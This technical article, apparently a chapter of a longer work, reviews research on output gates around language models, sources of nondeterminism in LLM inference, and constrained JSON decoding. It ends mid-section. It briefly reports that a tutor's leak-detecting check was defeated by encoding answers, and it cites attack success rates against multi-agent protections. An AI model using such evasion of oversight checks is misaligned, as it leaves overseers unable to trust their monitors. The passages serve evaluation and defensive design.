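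The template engine had already passed all 30 ordinary scenarios without a language model, so a perfect score cannot show what the model adds. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), a design for an assistant in electricity-grid control rooms, includes two baselines for comparison. One keeps the model and removes the enforcement layer, and the other keeps the enforcement layer and replaces the model with a rule-based router. Adding the second baseline to the briefing experiment, and asking readers which answers they preferred, would show whether the model is worth including.

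### Changing the model and breaking the contracts

Ahn and Kim next kept the harness fixed and changed the model. They ran the 30 ordinary questions three times on each of three models, at a temperature of 0.2.

| Model | Output valid at first attempt | Template used | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74/90 | 16 | 62/90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89/90 | 1 | 77/90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71/90 | 19 | 59/90 |
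| Total | 234/270 | 36 | 198/270 |

The five checks that Ahn and Kim call code-owned passed in all 270 runs. The model could hardly have made three of them fail, because code writes the trace, attaches the source links and generates the follow-up questions. The other two, for leaks and recommendations, depend on the model's text. But Claude had broken neither rule on the same ordinary questions even without the gate, and the test contained no adversarial prompts, so it does not show how GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash would respond to a demand for a target price. The result does confirm that the architecture divides the work as intended, so a team can change models without putting the trace or the source links at risk.

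The 72 runs that failed some check are harder to interpret. Eighteen lacked a required source reference and 20 lacked a required part of the answer, which accounts for at most 38 failures. So in at least 34 of the 72, the gate rejected the model's output and the reader got the template's answer instead. But the template took over in only 36 runs, so at least 36 failed runs delivered the model's own text after it had passed the gate. Later checks found these answers incomplete. A missing source reference is less serious than an unauthorised recommendation, but traceable sources are a main purpose of this assistant.

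These figures also confirm that the utility score in the main experiment used a looser standard. The harness scored 120 out of 120 there with Claude Sonnet 4, but the same model passed every check in only 62 of 90 runs on the same ordinary questions.

To check that the validators could reject a faulty answer, Ahn and Kim took one valid answer and made seven copies, each with a single fault. They removed a required claim, substituted an unrelated company, deleted a field from the trace, removed the company's name from the answer, inserted internal identifiers, replaced a link with "not-a-valid-url" and set the response time above the 1.5-second limit. The validators passed the original answer and caught all seven faults, each flagged only by the check responsible for it. But each fault was blatant and matched an existing check. Ahn and Kim did not test a link to a real but irrelevant document,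 or a revenue figure of 390 trillion won in place of 300.9 trillion.

The study also didn't test whether the approved claims were correct. All 109 claim references required by the 30 scenarios led to approved claims. However, each scenario fixes in advance which claims the assistant should select, so the result doesn't show that it would find the right ones for a new question. Ahn and Kim confined the study to contracts that code can check, and left the accuracy of claims and the quality of the investment analysis to later expert review. Code could compare a revenue figure with the official filing database, but someone who knows the business would have to judge whether a claim fairly summarises a company's strategy for AI memory chips. If a wrong claim gets approved, the harness will still supply it with a working source link and a complete trace.

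### Other experiments with a fixed model

A study of a mathematics tutor avoids several of these problems. In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, Kadir (2026) tested a gate meant to stop the tutor from giving away answers before students had done the reasoning themselves. The gate could replace a drafted reply with a template. Kadir released the same 599 drafts, written by Gemini 3.5, with and without the gate. A panel of three models judged the results without knowing which condition they came from, so the outcome measure was separate from the gate's rules.

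Without a gate, 181 replies were flagged by a majority of the panel for giving too much away. Logging the verdicts of a rule-based check without acting on them left that number unchanged. When the check could also replace replies, the number fell to 11, and a stricter gate brought it to zero. Enforcement therefore worked by the panel's judgment as well as the gate's own rules, but the strict gate replaced 581 of the 599 drafts, and average helpfulness fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2. Fixed scaffolding templates, with no model and no gate, also had no replies flagged by a majority of the panel and scored slightly higher for helpfulness, at 1.37.

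One prompt-only tutor, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a tutoring prompt and no gate, did surprisingly well, with 19 flagged replies and a helpfulness score of 1.90. Kadir changed both the model and the prompt, so the comparison can't isolate the prompt's effect. Still, a developer might reasonably prefer this tutor to one with a gate that discards nearly everything the model writes.

The panel, however, caught only about a tenth of the replies that a majority of three human raters later flagged as leaks. Kadir had the raters read 120 exchanges before and after the gate. Excluding replies the raters could not decide on, the majority flagged 32 of 117 original replies and 16 of 119 released ones, so by their count the gate halved the leaks. The rule-based check was also easy to defeat by encoding the answers. After Kadir tuned it to a perfect score on 200 test cases, it detected none of the leaks in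 200 new cases that used encoded answers.

*SOCpilot* (2026) is a closer parallel to Ahn and Kim. It tests an assistant that proposes responses to cyberattacks. Models from different providers received the same policy text and broke it at different rates. After a deterministic verifier removed actions that lacked the required approval, violations fell towards zero for every model, and the assistant still covered its tasks. Every violation broke one of two approval rules. The policy's other kinds of rule never applied, so the experiment mainly supports enforcing approvals.

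Code was far less effective in *MAS-Guard* (2026), which tested protections for groups of cooperating agents. Deterministic checks on message routing, format and permitted capabilities reduced the attack success rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%. Protections for the individual agents brought it down to 7.8%, and further checks on the meaning of messages to 5.1%. Such code cannot detect an attack that uses permitted routes and valid formats. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar limit for gates on database changes, which help only where code can tell from the state of the database whether a change follows the policy.

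Enforcement can also reduce the number of tasks a system completes. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran twelve combinations of model and harness on 82 computing tasks that remained solvable under a strict security policy. Success rates in the three policy conditions were 72.5%, 66.9% and 65.1%, with 2,952 runs in each. Ahn and Kim's utility score could not have detected such a loss, because it hardly distinguished good answers from other answers.

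### More structure around the same model: CogniConsole

In *CogniConsole*, Figueiredo and Franceschi (2026) also kept the model fixed, but varied how much structure surrounded it. CogniConsole is a layer that frames each task and selects the model's context, partly through code and partly through narrowly bounded prompts. They ran 489 probes in an interactive, multi-step environment, with scaffolding that ranged from unstructured to full. Output variance and the failure rate both fell as scaffolding increased. The abstract does not give the size of these effects, so they cannot be compared with Ahn and Kim's numbers.

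Both studies found that the software around an unchanged model can make it more reliable, but they tested different causes. Ahn and Kim switched off a gate that acts on finished text. CogniConsole changes what the model reads, so better instructions and more relevant context, rather than enforcement, could explain some or all of the improvement.

Figueiredo and Franceschi infer that many failures result from poorly specified control and not from a lack of capability. Because they used one fixed model, they can show that control matters but not how it compares with capability. Comparing the two would require an experiment that varies both and measures the same failures throughout.

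Other results suggest that the kind of structure matters more than the amount. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) gave coding agents a scratchpad for notes and a tool for tracking competing hypotheses. Both had limited effects. The agents mostly used the scratchpad to write down reasoning they already produced without it, and they rarely kept several hypotheses open. The tools added no information and enforced nothing. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds on a benchmark of general assistant tasks and found that more elaborate ones often brought no matching gain in accuracy.

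The right amount of structure may also depend on the job. In *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025), an earlier study of game dialogue led by Figueiredo, the character who guides the player benefited from rigid structure, while the suspects needed looser rules so they could improvise. An investment-briefing assistant's job is closer to the guide's. A cleaner test of scaffolding would hold the model fixed and change one feature at a time. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes such a test, comparing a plain chatbot, a version that must first ask for missing details, and a version that must get the user to confirm a plan.

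### What the reader gets when a check fails

When a gate rejects an answer, the application can refuse, remove the offending part, ask the model to try again, call a human or substitute a prepared answer. Ahn and Kim chose the prepared answer, and much of the harness's advantage over the external filter depends on that choice. A prepared answer suits a briefing assistant because a summary of approved facts about the right company is often useful, even if it is less fluent than the model's version.

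It suits other requests less well. Someone who asks whether to buy a stock and receives a financial summary may take it as a hint, so a template for that case should state that the assistant does not make recommendations and then offer the figures. Templates need testing too. When Kadir repeated the tutor experiment with 480 new attempts to extract answers, a gate with an added model-based check reduced flagged exchanges from 42 to 8. In one of those eight, the original exchange had been safe and the fallback introduced the problem.

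Prepared answers can also hide a model's failures. Readers of the briefing assistant would see well-formed answers whether the template replaced the model's output in one run out of 90, as with GPT-4.1 mini, or in 19, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ahn and Kim's trace records each fallback, so a team can track the rate and investigate if it rises after a model update. If the rate approaches the 97% of Kadir's strict gate, nearly all the answers come from the template, and the team is paying for model output that readers rarely see.

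A template engine produces the same text every time it is given the same claims and question. The models' answers varied even at a temperature of 0.2, and the three repeats received the same overall verdict in only 82% of the 90 combinations of model and question. To get identical answers from a model, a developer has to control how the server computes the logits and how the decoder uses them to pick tokens.

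## Making the same request give the same answer

Even with greedy decoding, the same request can produce many different texts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes an experiment in which the AI company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

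All 1,000 texts, each 1,000 tokens long, were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The remaining differences arose later in the texts.

### Why other people's requests change the answer

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000. The same happens with the next two fours, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair rounds to 1000 and the second gives 8, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010. The exact total is 1012. Real hardware works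 in binary and usually keeps more digits, so the errors are much smaller, but a forward pass involves an enormous number of additions.

The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most LLMs, has many cores that work in parallel, and a single request often cannot keep them all busy. Servers therefore process requests from different users together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two cores and a row of four numbers for each request. If the batch contains one row, the software splits it so that both cores have work, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, each core takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. With the numbers above, the result for the same request would be 1010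 if it is processed alone and 1000 if it is in a batch of four.

The forward pass of an LLM normally contains no operation whose result depends on which parallel core finishes first, although many engineers had blamed the unpredictable finishing order for varying answers. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. The server is therefore deterministic in a narrow sense, because the same complete set of requests produces the same outputs, but each user controls only one of those requests.

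Rounding differences seldom matter, because the leading token is usually well ahead, but they do when the top tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny numerical change reverses their order, and the model then continues from different text.

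In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests through Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then under realistic traffic. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512 tokens. Once they differed, they rarely converged again. Longer answers are more likely to differ. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of changing, 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one change.

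### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out individual operations, so that they add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. Such kernels are called batch-invariant. Three operations in the forward pass needed changing because they add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation divides each token's internal numbers by their root mean square, which requires summing their squares. In the batch-invariant version, a single core always computes the whole sum for a given token. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

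In matrix multiplication, every output number is a sum of products. Standard software adjusts its block size to suit the batch, and may split one sum between several cores when the batch is small. The researchers used one configuration for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues later measured a 63% loss in peak speed with the same kernels on a matrix size taken from Llama 3.1 8B, so the slowdown varies a good deal with the model and the hardware.

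Attention, the operation that combines information from all the earlier tokens, is harder to fix because there are more tokens to combine as the text grows. Processing a long conversation on one core would be too slow, so the software has to split it. The software usually chooses how many pieces will keep the GPU busy and makes them equal, for example four pieces of 250 for 1,000 tokens, so the number of pieces depends on the load. The batch-invariant version sets the size of each piece instead. With a size of 256, it splits the same 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

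The server must also combine new tokens with the stored ones before attention starts. With blocks of 32, 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones take up five blocks if the kernel handles them separately but four if it handles them together, so the two arrangements add the numbers in different orders.

With all three changes, the 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. The researchers measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using one GPU and vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving LLMs. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the default.

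### Cheaper methods

SGLang, another open-source server, adopted the batch-invariant kernels within weeks and added faster attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster of its three attention implementations. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. LMSYS still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

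SGLang also made random sampling repeatable. For each candidate token i, it adds a noise term gᵢ to the logit and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = argmaxᵢ (zᵢ / T + gᵢ), where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

Here uᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the software calculates from a seed, an integer supplied with the request. The airline assistant's three candidates from earlier have logits of 2.5 for looking up the booking, 1.35 for escalating to a human and 1.0 for asking a question. If a seed gives noise of 0.2, 1.7 and −0.3 at T = 1, adding it to the logits gives 2.7, 3.05 and 0.7, so the assistant escalates. The same seed always gives the same noise, so the choice is also the same if the logits are. Across many seeds, the choices follow the softmax probabilities, and the assistant escalates about 21% of the time.

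A drawback of batch-invariant kernels is that every request in the batch has to use them. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests at once on SGLang and got a total of 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to run in deterministic mode, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

LLM-42, released by Gond and colleagues in January 2026, avoids this by generating tokens first and checking them afterwards. The server generates, say, three tokens by the ordinary fast method. It then recomputes them together in a separate pass whose batch shape never changes, so the additions always happen in the same order. If all three tokens match, the server keeps them, along with a fourth that the checking pass also produces. If the second one differs, the server keeps the first, takes the second from the checking pass and discards the third.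 It also overwrites the stored attention data with the checked version, because small errors left there could alter later tokens. Only requests that ask for determinism are checked, and their users receive tokens only after the check. In the eleven-request test, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second.

Large checking windows use the GPU efficiently, but an early mismatch wastes the work on every token after it. Recomputation added 7% to the work with windows of 32 tokens and 46% with windows of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small windows from several requests in one pass.

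CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps the standard kernels but always gives them a batch of the same shape, because most of them treat every position in a batch alike when the batch size is fixed. It processes each user's prompt on its own, then generates answers in a batch with exactly 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy tokens. A few operations need more than this, so CoRun also turns off attention splitting during generation, fixes the order in which several GPUs combine their results, and ties the random numbers to the request instead of its place in the batch.

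On three large models, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In one run with Qwen3-235B, generation took 37 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 124 seconds in batch-invariant mode. CoRun works best when the server is full. With a single active request and more than 64 places to fill, it was slower than batch-invariant mode.

Zhao and colleagues prove that CoRun's outputs cannot depend on other traffic, assuming that the kernels behave as described and the hardware and software stay the same. They also tested it with 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer. Comparing only the words of such short answers would have missed the split in the Feynman texts, but the test also compared the exact probabilities of the chosen tokens, which can reveal rounding differences before they change any text.

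The two teams report conflicting results for LLM-42. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload, even when every request needed determinism, and it recomputed at most 11% of tokens. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request needed determinism. It rejected 18% of tokens on Qwen3-8B and 45% on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. They suggest that a small rounding difference in such a model can send a token to different sub-networks. Each team tested its own system against a rival's, and the two teams used different models, so a developer would need to run both systems on the intended workload to compare them.

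### What servers and commercial services offer now

A developer who runs an open-weight model in vLLM can now make its output deterministic with one setting. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta but works with dozens of tested models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. It also supports seeded sampling above temperature zero. An earlier version of the documentation listed NVIDIA's H100 generation or newer as a requirement, but the current one includes older NVIDIA chips and some AMD and Intel hardware.

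Developers should test vLLM's batch-invariance setting on their own machines. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) reports that none of the small models tested with vLLM's first implementation was batch-invariant. The tests did not include Qwen3-8B, the model for which vLLM's programmers had claimed success. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, an engineer's write-up, describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 chips with batch invariance switched on, but passed on other hardware.

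Closed commercial models offer less support for repeatable outputs than they used to. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a seed parameter for "mostly deterministic" outputs and a fingerprint that changed when the company altered its servers. OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, marks both as deprecated and warns that "determinism is not guaranteed". A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API*, points out that the company's newer interface has no seed. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match. Anthropic's *Create a Message* lists neither a seed nor a temperature parameter. For versions that accept a temperature, Anthropic's documentation for its Ruby library says that results will not be fully deterministic even at zero.

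### What an exact replay needs

Reproducing a run takes much more than a seed. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed one part of the server at a time while decoding greedily. Switching between two attention implementations changed the text of 39% to 55% of answers to mathematics problems, depending on the model, while repeated runs with the same implementation differed in less than 1% of cases. Turning on prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when several prompts begin with the same text, changed 30% to 52% of answers. An airline assistant that starts every conversation with the same long system prompt is an obvious candidate for prefix caching.

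The left column below summarizes Verma's list of what to record for an exact replay. The right column lists what a developer can record when the provider runs a closed model.

| Needed for an exact replay | Available with a closed model |
|---|---|
| exact weights, tokenizer and any compression of the weights | the model's name |
| full input, including the markers around each message | the request as sent, without the provider's formatting |
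| temperature, length limit, stopping rules, seed and random state | whichever settings the provider exposes |
| versions of the server software, drivers and attention implementation | nothing |
| type and number of GPUs, and how the model is divided among them | nothing |
| other requests in the batch, and their order | nothing |
| cached computation reused from earlier requests | the number of reused tokens |

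With a working batch-invariant server, there is no need to record other requests, but the other items in the table are still needed. CoRun's guarantee, for example, does not cover a different type of GPU or a new version of the kernels. Verma describes even the full list as necessary but not sufficient, since one remaining nondeterministic operation can make the answers differ. For an agent, the harness must also supply the recorded tool results.

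With a closed model, a developer can still feed the model's stored outputs back through the harness and check that the code makes the same decisions. This tests the gates and the parser, but not whether the model would produce those outputs again.

### When identical text is worth the cost

Getting identical text from repeated requests is most useful for isolating the effect of one change. When xAI removed lines from Grok's prompt to find the cause of the July 2025 incident, any difference between two outputs could have come from the missing line or from ordinary variation between runs. A deterministic server with a fixed seed removes that variation. An auditor with access to the weights and the server set-up could also rerun a disputed request. Matching text would be strong evidence that the recorded model and prompt had produced the original, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret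 because a new driver could also cause it.

Customers usually care more about the substance of an answer than its exact wording. Verma ran the same 1,000 mathematics problems through three models with prefix caching on and off. Between 34% and 47% of the texts changed, but average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Even so, 1.1% to 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right. Whether that is tolerable depends on the application, and an airline might accept it for questions about baggage allowances but not about refunds.

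Other studies have found larger effects. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Atıl and colleagues on hosted models, run at settings meant to make output deterministic, in which the best and worst task results obtainable from repeated runs differed by up to 70%. A team that runs a benchmark only once per model on such a service could easily mistake this variation for a real difference between the models.

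### What a single fixed answer can hide

Joshi and colleagues object to making determinism the default goal. They argue that an LLM assigns probabilities to many possible answers, so an evaluator who looks at one fixed answer per prompt learns little about the rest. They report that repeated sampling and rewording of the prompts exposed rare but dangerous outputs that single-answer tests missed. Models that seemed perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the wording changed. They add that once someone finds an attack, determinism makes it work every time.

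Testing with greedy decoding can miss rare outputs. If an assistant gives a harmful reply to a question in 1% of random samples, a greedy test will probably never show it, but 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

However, this is an argument against testing with one greedy answer, which batch-invariant servers do not require. An evaluator can run the same prompt with 1,000 different seeds to see the spread of answers, then reproduce any harmful one exactly by reusing its seed. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental numerical variation, and only the numerical variation needs to be removed.

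Accidental variation is also a poor guide to what a model might output. Rounding errors could change token 103 of the Feynman text only because the two leading candidates had almost equal logits. Sampling at temperature 1 would therefore have picked each about equally often. But the rounding errors produced a split of 992 to 8, which mostly reflects the mix of batch sizes on the server that day.

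Joshi and colleagues' finding about rewording matters more for an application that always decodes greedily. A deterministic server guarantees the same answer only for identical input. The airline's customers will phrase their requests differently, and a harness that inserts the customer's name or the current time makes every prompt different. A correct answer in testing therefore does not guarantee a correct answer for the next customer with the same problem.

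An answer can be repeatable and still be wrong. In another of Verma's experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on a mathematics test when the software cut off its answers after eight tokens, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. A deterministic server would reproduce either score. Repeatability does make such errors easier to diagnose, because an engineer can trigger the failure at will and confirm that a fix works. But keeping the order of addition constant does not rule out any particular output. To do that, the server has to restrict which tokens the decoder can choose.

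## Forcing output into a fixed format: JSON schemas

The airline's harness can cancel a flight only if it can find the booking number in the model's output. Developers therefore often ask for JSON, with a schema that lists the fields and their allowed values. The airline's schema might require a "booking" field with six letters or digits and an "action" field with one of a few listed values.

The simplest approach is to put the schema in the prompt. The harness can also validate the finished text and ask the model to try again if the text doesn't match the schema. With constrained decoding, the server blocks every token that would violate the schema. OpenAI's API offers this as Structured Outputs, and vLLM and SGLang offer it for open-weight models.

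### How the server blocks illegal tokens

Software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid text. For a simple schema, the grammar can be a finite state machine, which lists the possible positions in a record and the characters that may follow each one. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how Outlines, a widely used library, tracks the current position this way. Records nested inside other records need a more general grammar, and the software must also track which brackets are still open.

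Suppose the model has written "K7Q" as the start of the booking number. The grammar now requires three more characters before the closing quotation mark, so a token such as "2Z" is legal, but a quotation mark on its own is not. The software must check every token in the vocabulary this way at each step. Microsoft's *AI Controller Interface* speeds this up by storing the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens that begin with the same characters share a branch, so one illegal character can rule out many tokens at once. The CPU does this work while the GPU runs the forward pass.

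The server then sets the logits of all illegal tokens to negative infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. The remaining probabilities have to add up to 1 again. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

P′(s) = P(s) / Z for a legal token s, and 0 for an illegal one

Z = Σ P(s′), summed over all legal tokens s′

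P(s) is the model's own probability for the token, given the text so far, and Z is the total probability of the legal tokens. Suppose the schema allows only two actions, "refund as voucher" and "escalate", and the model is about to write the first token of the action.

| Candidate token | Logit | Model's probability | Masked logit | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 1.61 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.71 |
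| escalate | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| cancel | 0.69 | 0.20 | −∞ | 0 |
| wait | 0 | 0.10 | −∞ | 0 |

Here Z is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the probability of "refund" rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. The decoder picks one of the two legal tokens, the grammar moves to its next state, and the process repeats.

### Why masking can reverse the model's preference

Suppose each phrase is one token, and after "refund" the model gives "in cash" a probability of 0.9 and "as voucher" 0.1. The schema forbids cash refunds, so the mask raises the probability of "as voucher" to 1. After "escalate", the model always ends the value. The application therefore outputs a voucher refund 71% of the time and escalates the other 29%.

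Without a mask, the model would write "refund as voucher" only 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.1) and "escalate" 20% of the time. The other 75% of its outputs would be invalid. Among the valid outputs alone, 80% would be "escalate". Masking reverses this preference because "refund" owes most of its initial probability to cash refunds, which the schema rules out only at the next step. (Renaming the voucher option "voucher" would avoid this particular problem, because "refund" would then be illegal from the start.)

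Grammar-aligned decoding is meant to sample from the model's own distribution, restricted to valid outputs. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) note in *The Format Tax* that exact sampling is intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it. Validate-and-retry produces this distribution if the harness discards each invalid output and samples again from the same prompt until one is valid. In the example, that would take four attempts on average.

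### Schema coverage and speed

JSON Schema, the standard language for these descriptions, has dozens of features, and no engine supports them all. For *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), Geng, Cooper and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six constrained-decoding systems. The table shows the share of schemas for which each approach produced a valid record. The open engines and the prompt-only baseline used a small Llama model, so their figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

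| Approach | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |

OpenAI's low scores mostly reflect schemas that its API refused to accept. Its output was valid for every one of the largest schemas it accepted. XGrammar accepted most schemas but did not enforce all their rules. In JSON Schema's official test suite, it allowed at least one invalid record in 38 of 45 feature categories, while Guidance did so in one. A developer should therefore validate the finished record even when the server uses a mask. A refused schema is easier to handle because the developer learns of it before the application goes live.

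Masking can make generation slower or faster. On the function-call schemas, the model took a median of 15 milliseconds per token without masking, about 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines, and 6 with Guidance. Guidance saves time by inserting text without running the model when the grammar allows only one continuation, as with a required field name. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to compile each schema, and up to ten minutes for schemas with certain features. Guidance did best on most measures, but the benchmark comes from the Guidance project.

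Large schemas were still a problem in 2026, when *ExtractBench* ran 210 extractions from documents by prompting, then repeated them with the providers' structured-output modes. Stray commas and truncated JSON caused 39% of the errors in the prompted runs. The structured modes should have prevented these errors, but they rejected some schemas, and accuracy sometimes fell on those they accepted. Neither approach produced any valid records for company filings with a 369-field schema.

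On more ordinary schemas, recent models usually get the format right without a mask. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a schema in their input, and the top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, returned a valid record 99.3% of the time. *DConstrain* (2026) extends masking to diffusion language models, which can fill in several positions at once instead of writing from left to right, and reports valid records in all 2,495 test cases.

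### What retries can fix

If a model produces a valid record 90% of the time and its failures are independent, three attempts will all fail once in 1,000 cases. In practice, failures are often related, since a model that misreads a schema may misread it every time. With greedy decoding on a deterministic server, the same request returns the same invalid text. A harness that retries should therefore sample with a new seed or add the validator's error message to the prompt.

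*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) compares plain and constrained JSON on first-attempt and final accuracy, averaged over many models. Constrained JSON was slightly less accurate on the first attempt in three of the four tasks, but it had higher final accuracy in all four and used fewer tokens.

| Record type | Plain JSON: first attempt | Plain JSON: final | Plain JSON: tokens | Constrained JSON: first attempt | Constrained JSON: final | Constrained JSON: tokens |
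|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| users | 94.8% | 94.8% | 1,078 | 92.9% | 100% | 556 |
| order | 81.9% | 81.9% | 1,746 | 78.6% | 83.3% | 1,255 |
| company | 18.6% | 43.8% | 3,575 | 21.9% | 48.1% | 2,592 |
| invoice | 90.0% | 90.0% | 1,723 | 87.6% | 95.2% | 1,349 |

These averages combine very different results from individual models. Constrained decoding helped some weaker models, but the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes 4 405B, a large model, fell from 92.5% to 35.0%.

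### Whether a required format harms reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a strict format. Letting a model answer in prose and then converting the answer to the format avoided most of the loss. But strict formats helped on some classification tasks, perhaps because they limited the model to the permitted answers.

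Will Kurt of dottxt, the company behind Outlines, replied that the tests had used poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts and a schema that had a field for reasoning before the answer. This time, constrained decoding was as accurate as unconstrained decoding or slightly more accurate. On school mathematics problems, for example, the model scored 80.1% without constraints and between 81.6% and 83.8% with them, depending on the engine.

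Lee and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose from being asked for a format and how much from the mask that enforces it. Six open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the server also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 56% to 92% but did not make the answers more accurate.

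Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when asked for a format. Masking could still do harm. GPT-5.4 nano did well with JSON, but its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points when the server enforced XML, another data format. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" without doing the calculation.

In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% in prose to 52.5% with a long JSON schema. Much of the drop came from the token limit, which cut off 49% of the JSON answers. With four times the limit, accuracy recovered to 84.0%. In a separate comparison, a short schema with a single field for reasoning did not lower Haiku's accuracy. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points with the long schema even though none of its answers hit the limit, so truncation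 cannot explain every loss.

Fan argues that models with spare capacity can follow a format without losing accuracy. The main example is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored about 89% both with and without JSON. But when Fan later reran the tests with the long schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch, while its other results stayed stable. Fan blames changes to the provider's servers. Even if that is right, an application that used this schema would have become much less accurate without any change to its own code.

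Fan tested providers' interfaces and requests for JSON, but not schema-enforced token masking. Nguyen and colleagues tested masking in October 2026, using the same prompt and output format with and without constrained decoding. It matched or beat unconstrained decoding across their comparisons. The largest gains, up to 17.4 points, came from schemas that also restricted the answer itself, for instance to exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four names.

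They also prove that masking the final answer cannot make the correct one less likely, provided the schema allows it and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. The mask divides the correct answer's probability by Z at each step, and Z is never greater than 1. The proof does not extend to masks that also cover the reasoning, since these can block a useful line of thought. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a mathematics competition by 6.6 points.

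The main problem may be having to reason inside a demanding format, which would explain most of these results. The usual remedy is to let the model reason first and format its answer afterwards. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. The second call roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting a model think before its visible answer improved accuracy about as often, but worsened it in 11 of the 72 comparisons. Simple tasks may need neither approach. Fan cites a study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

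### Valid records with wrong values

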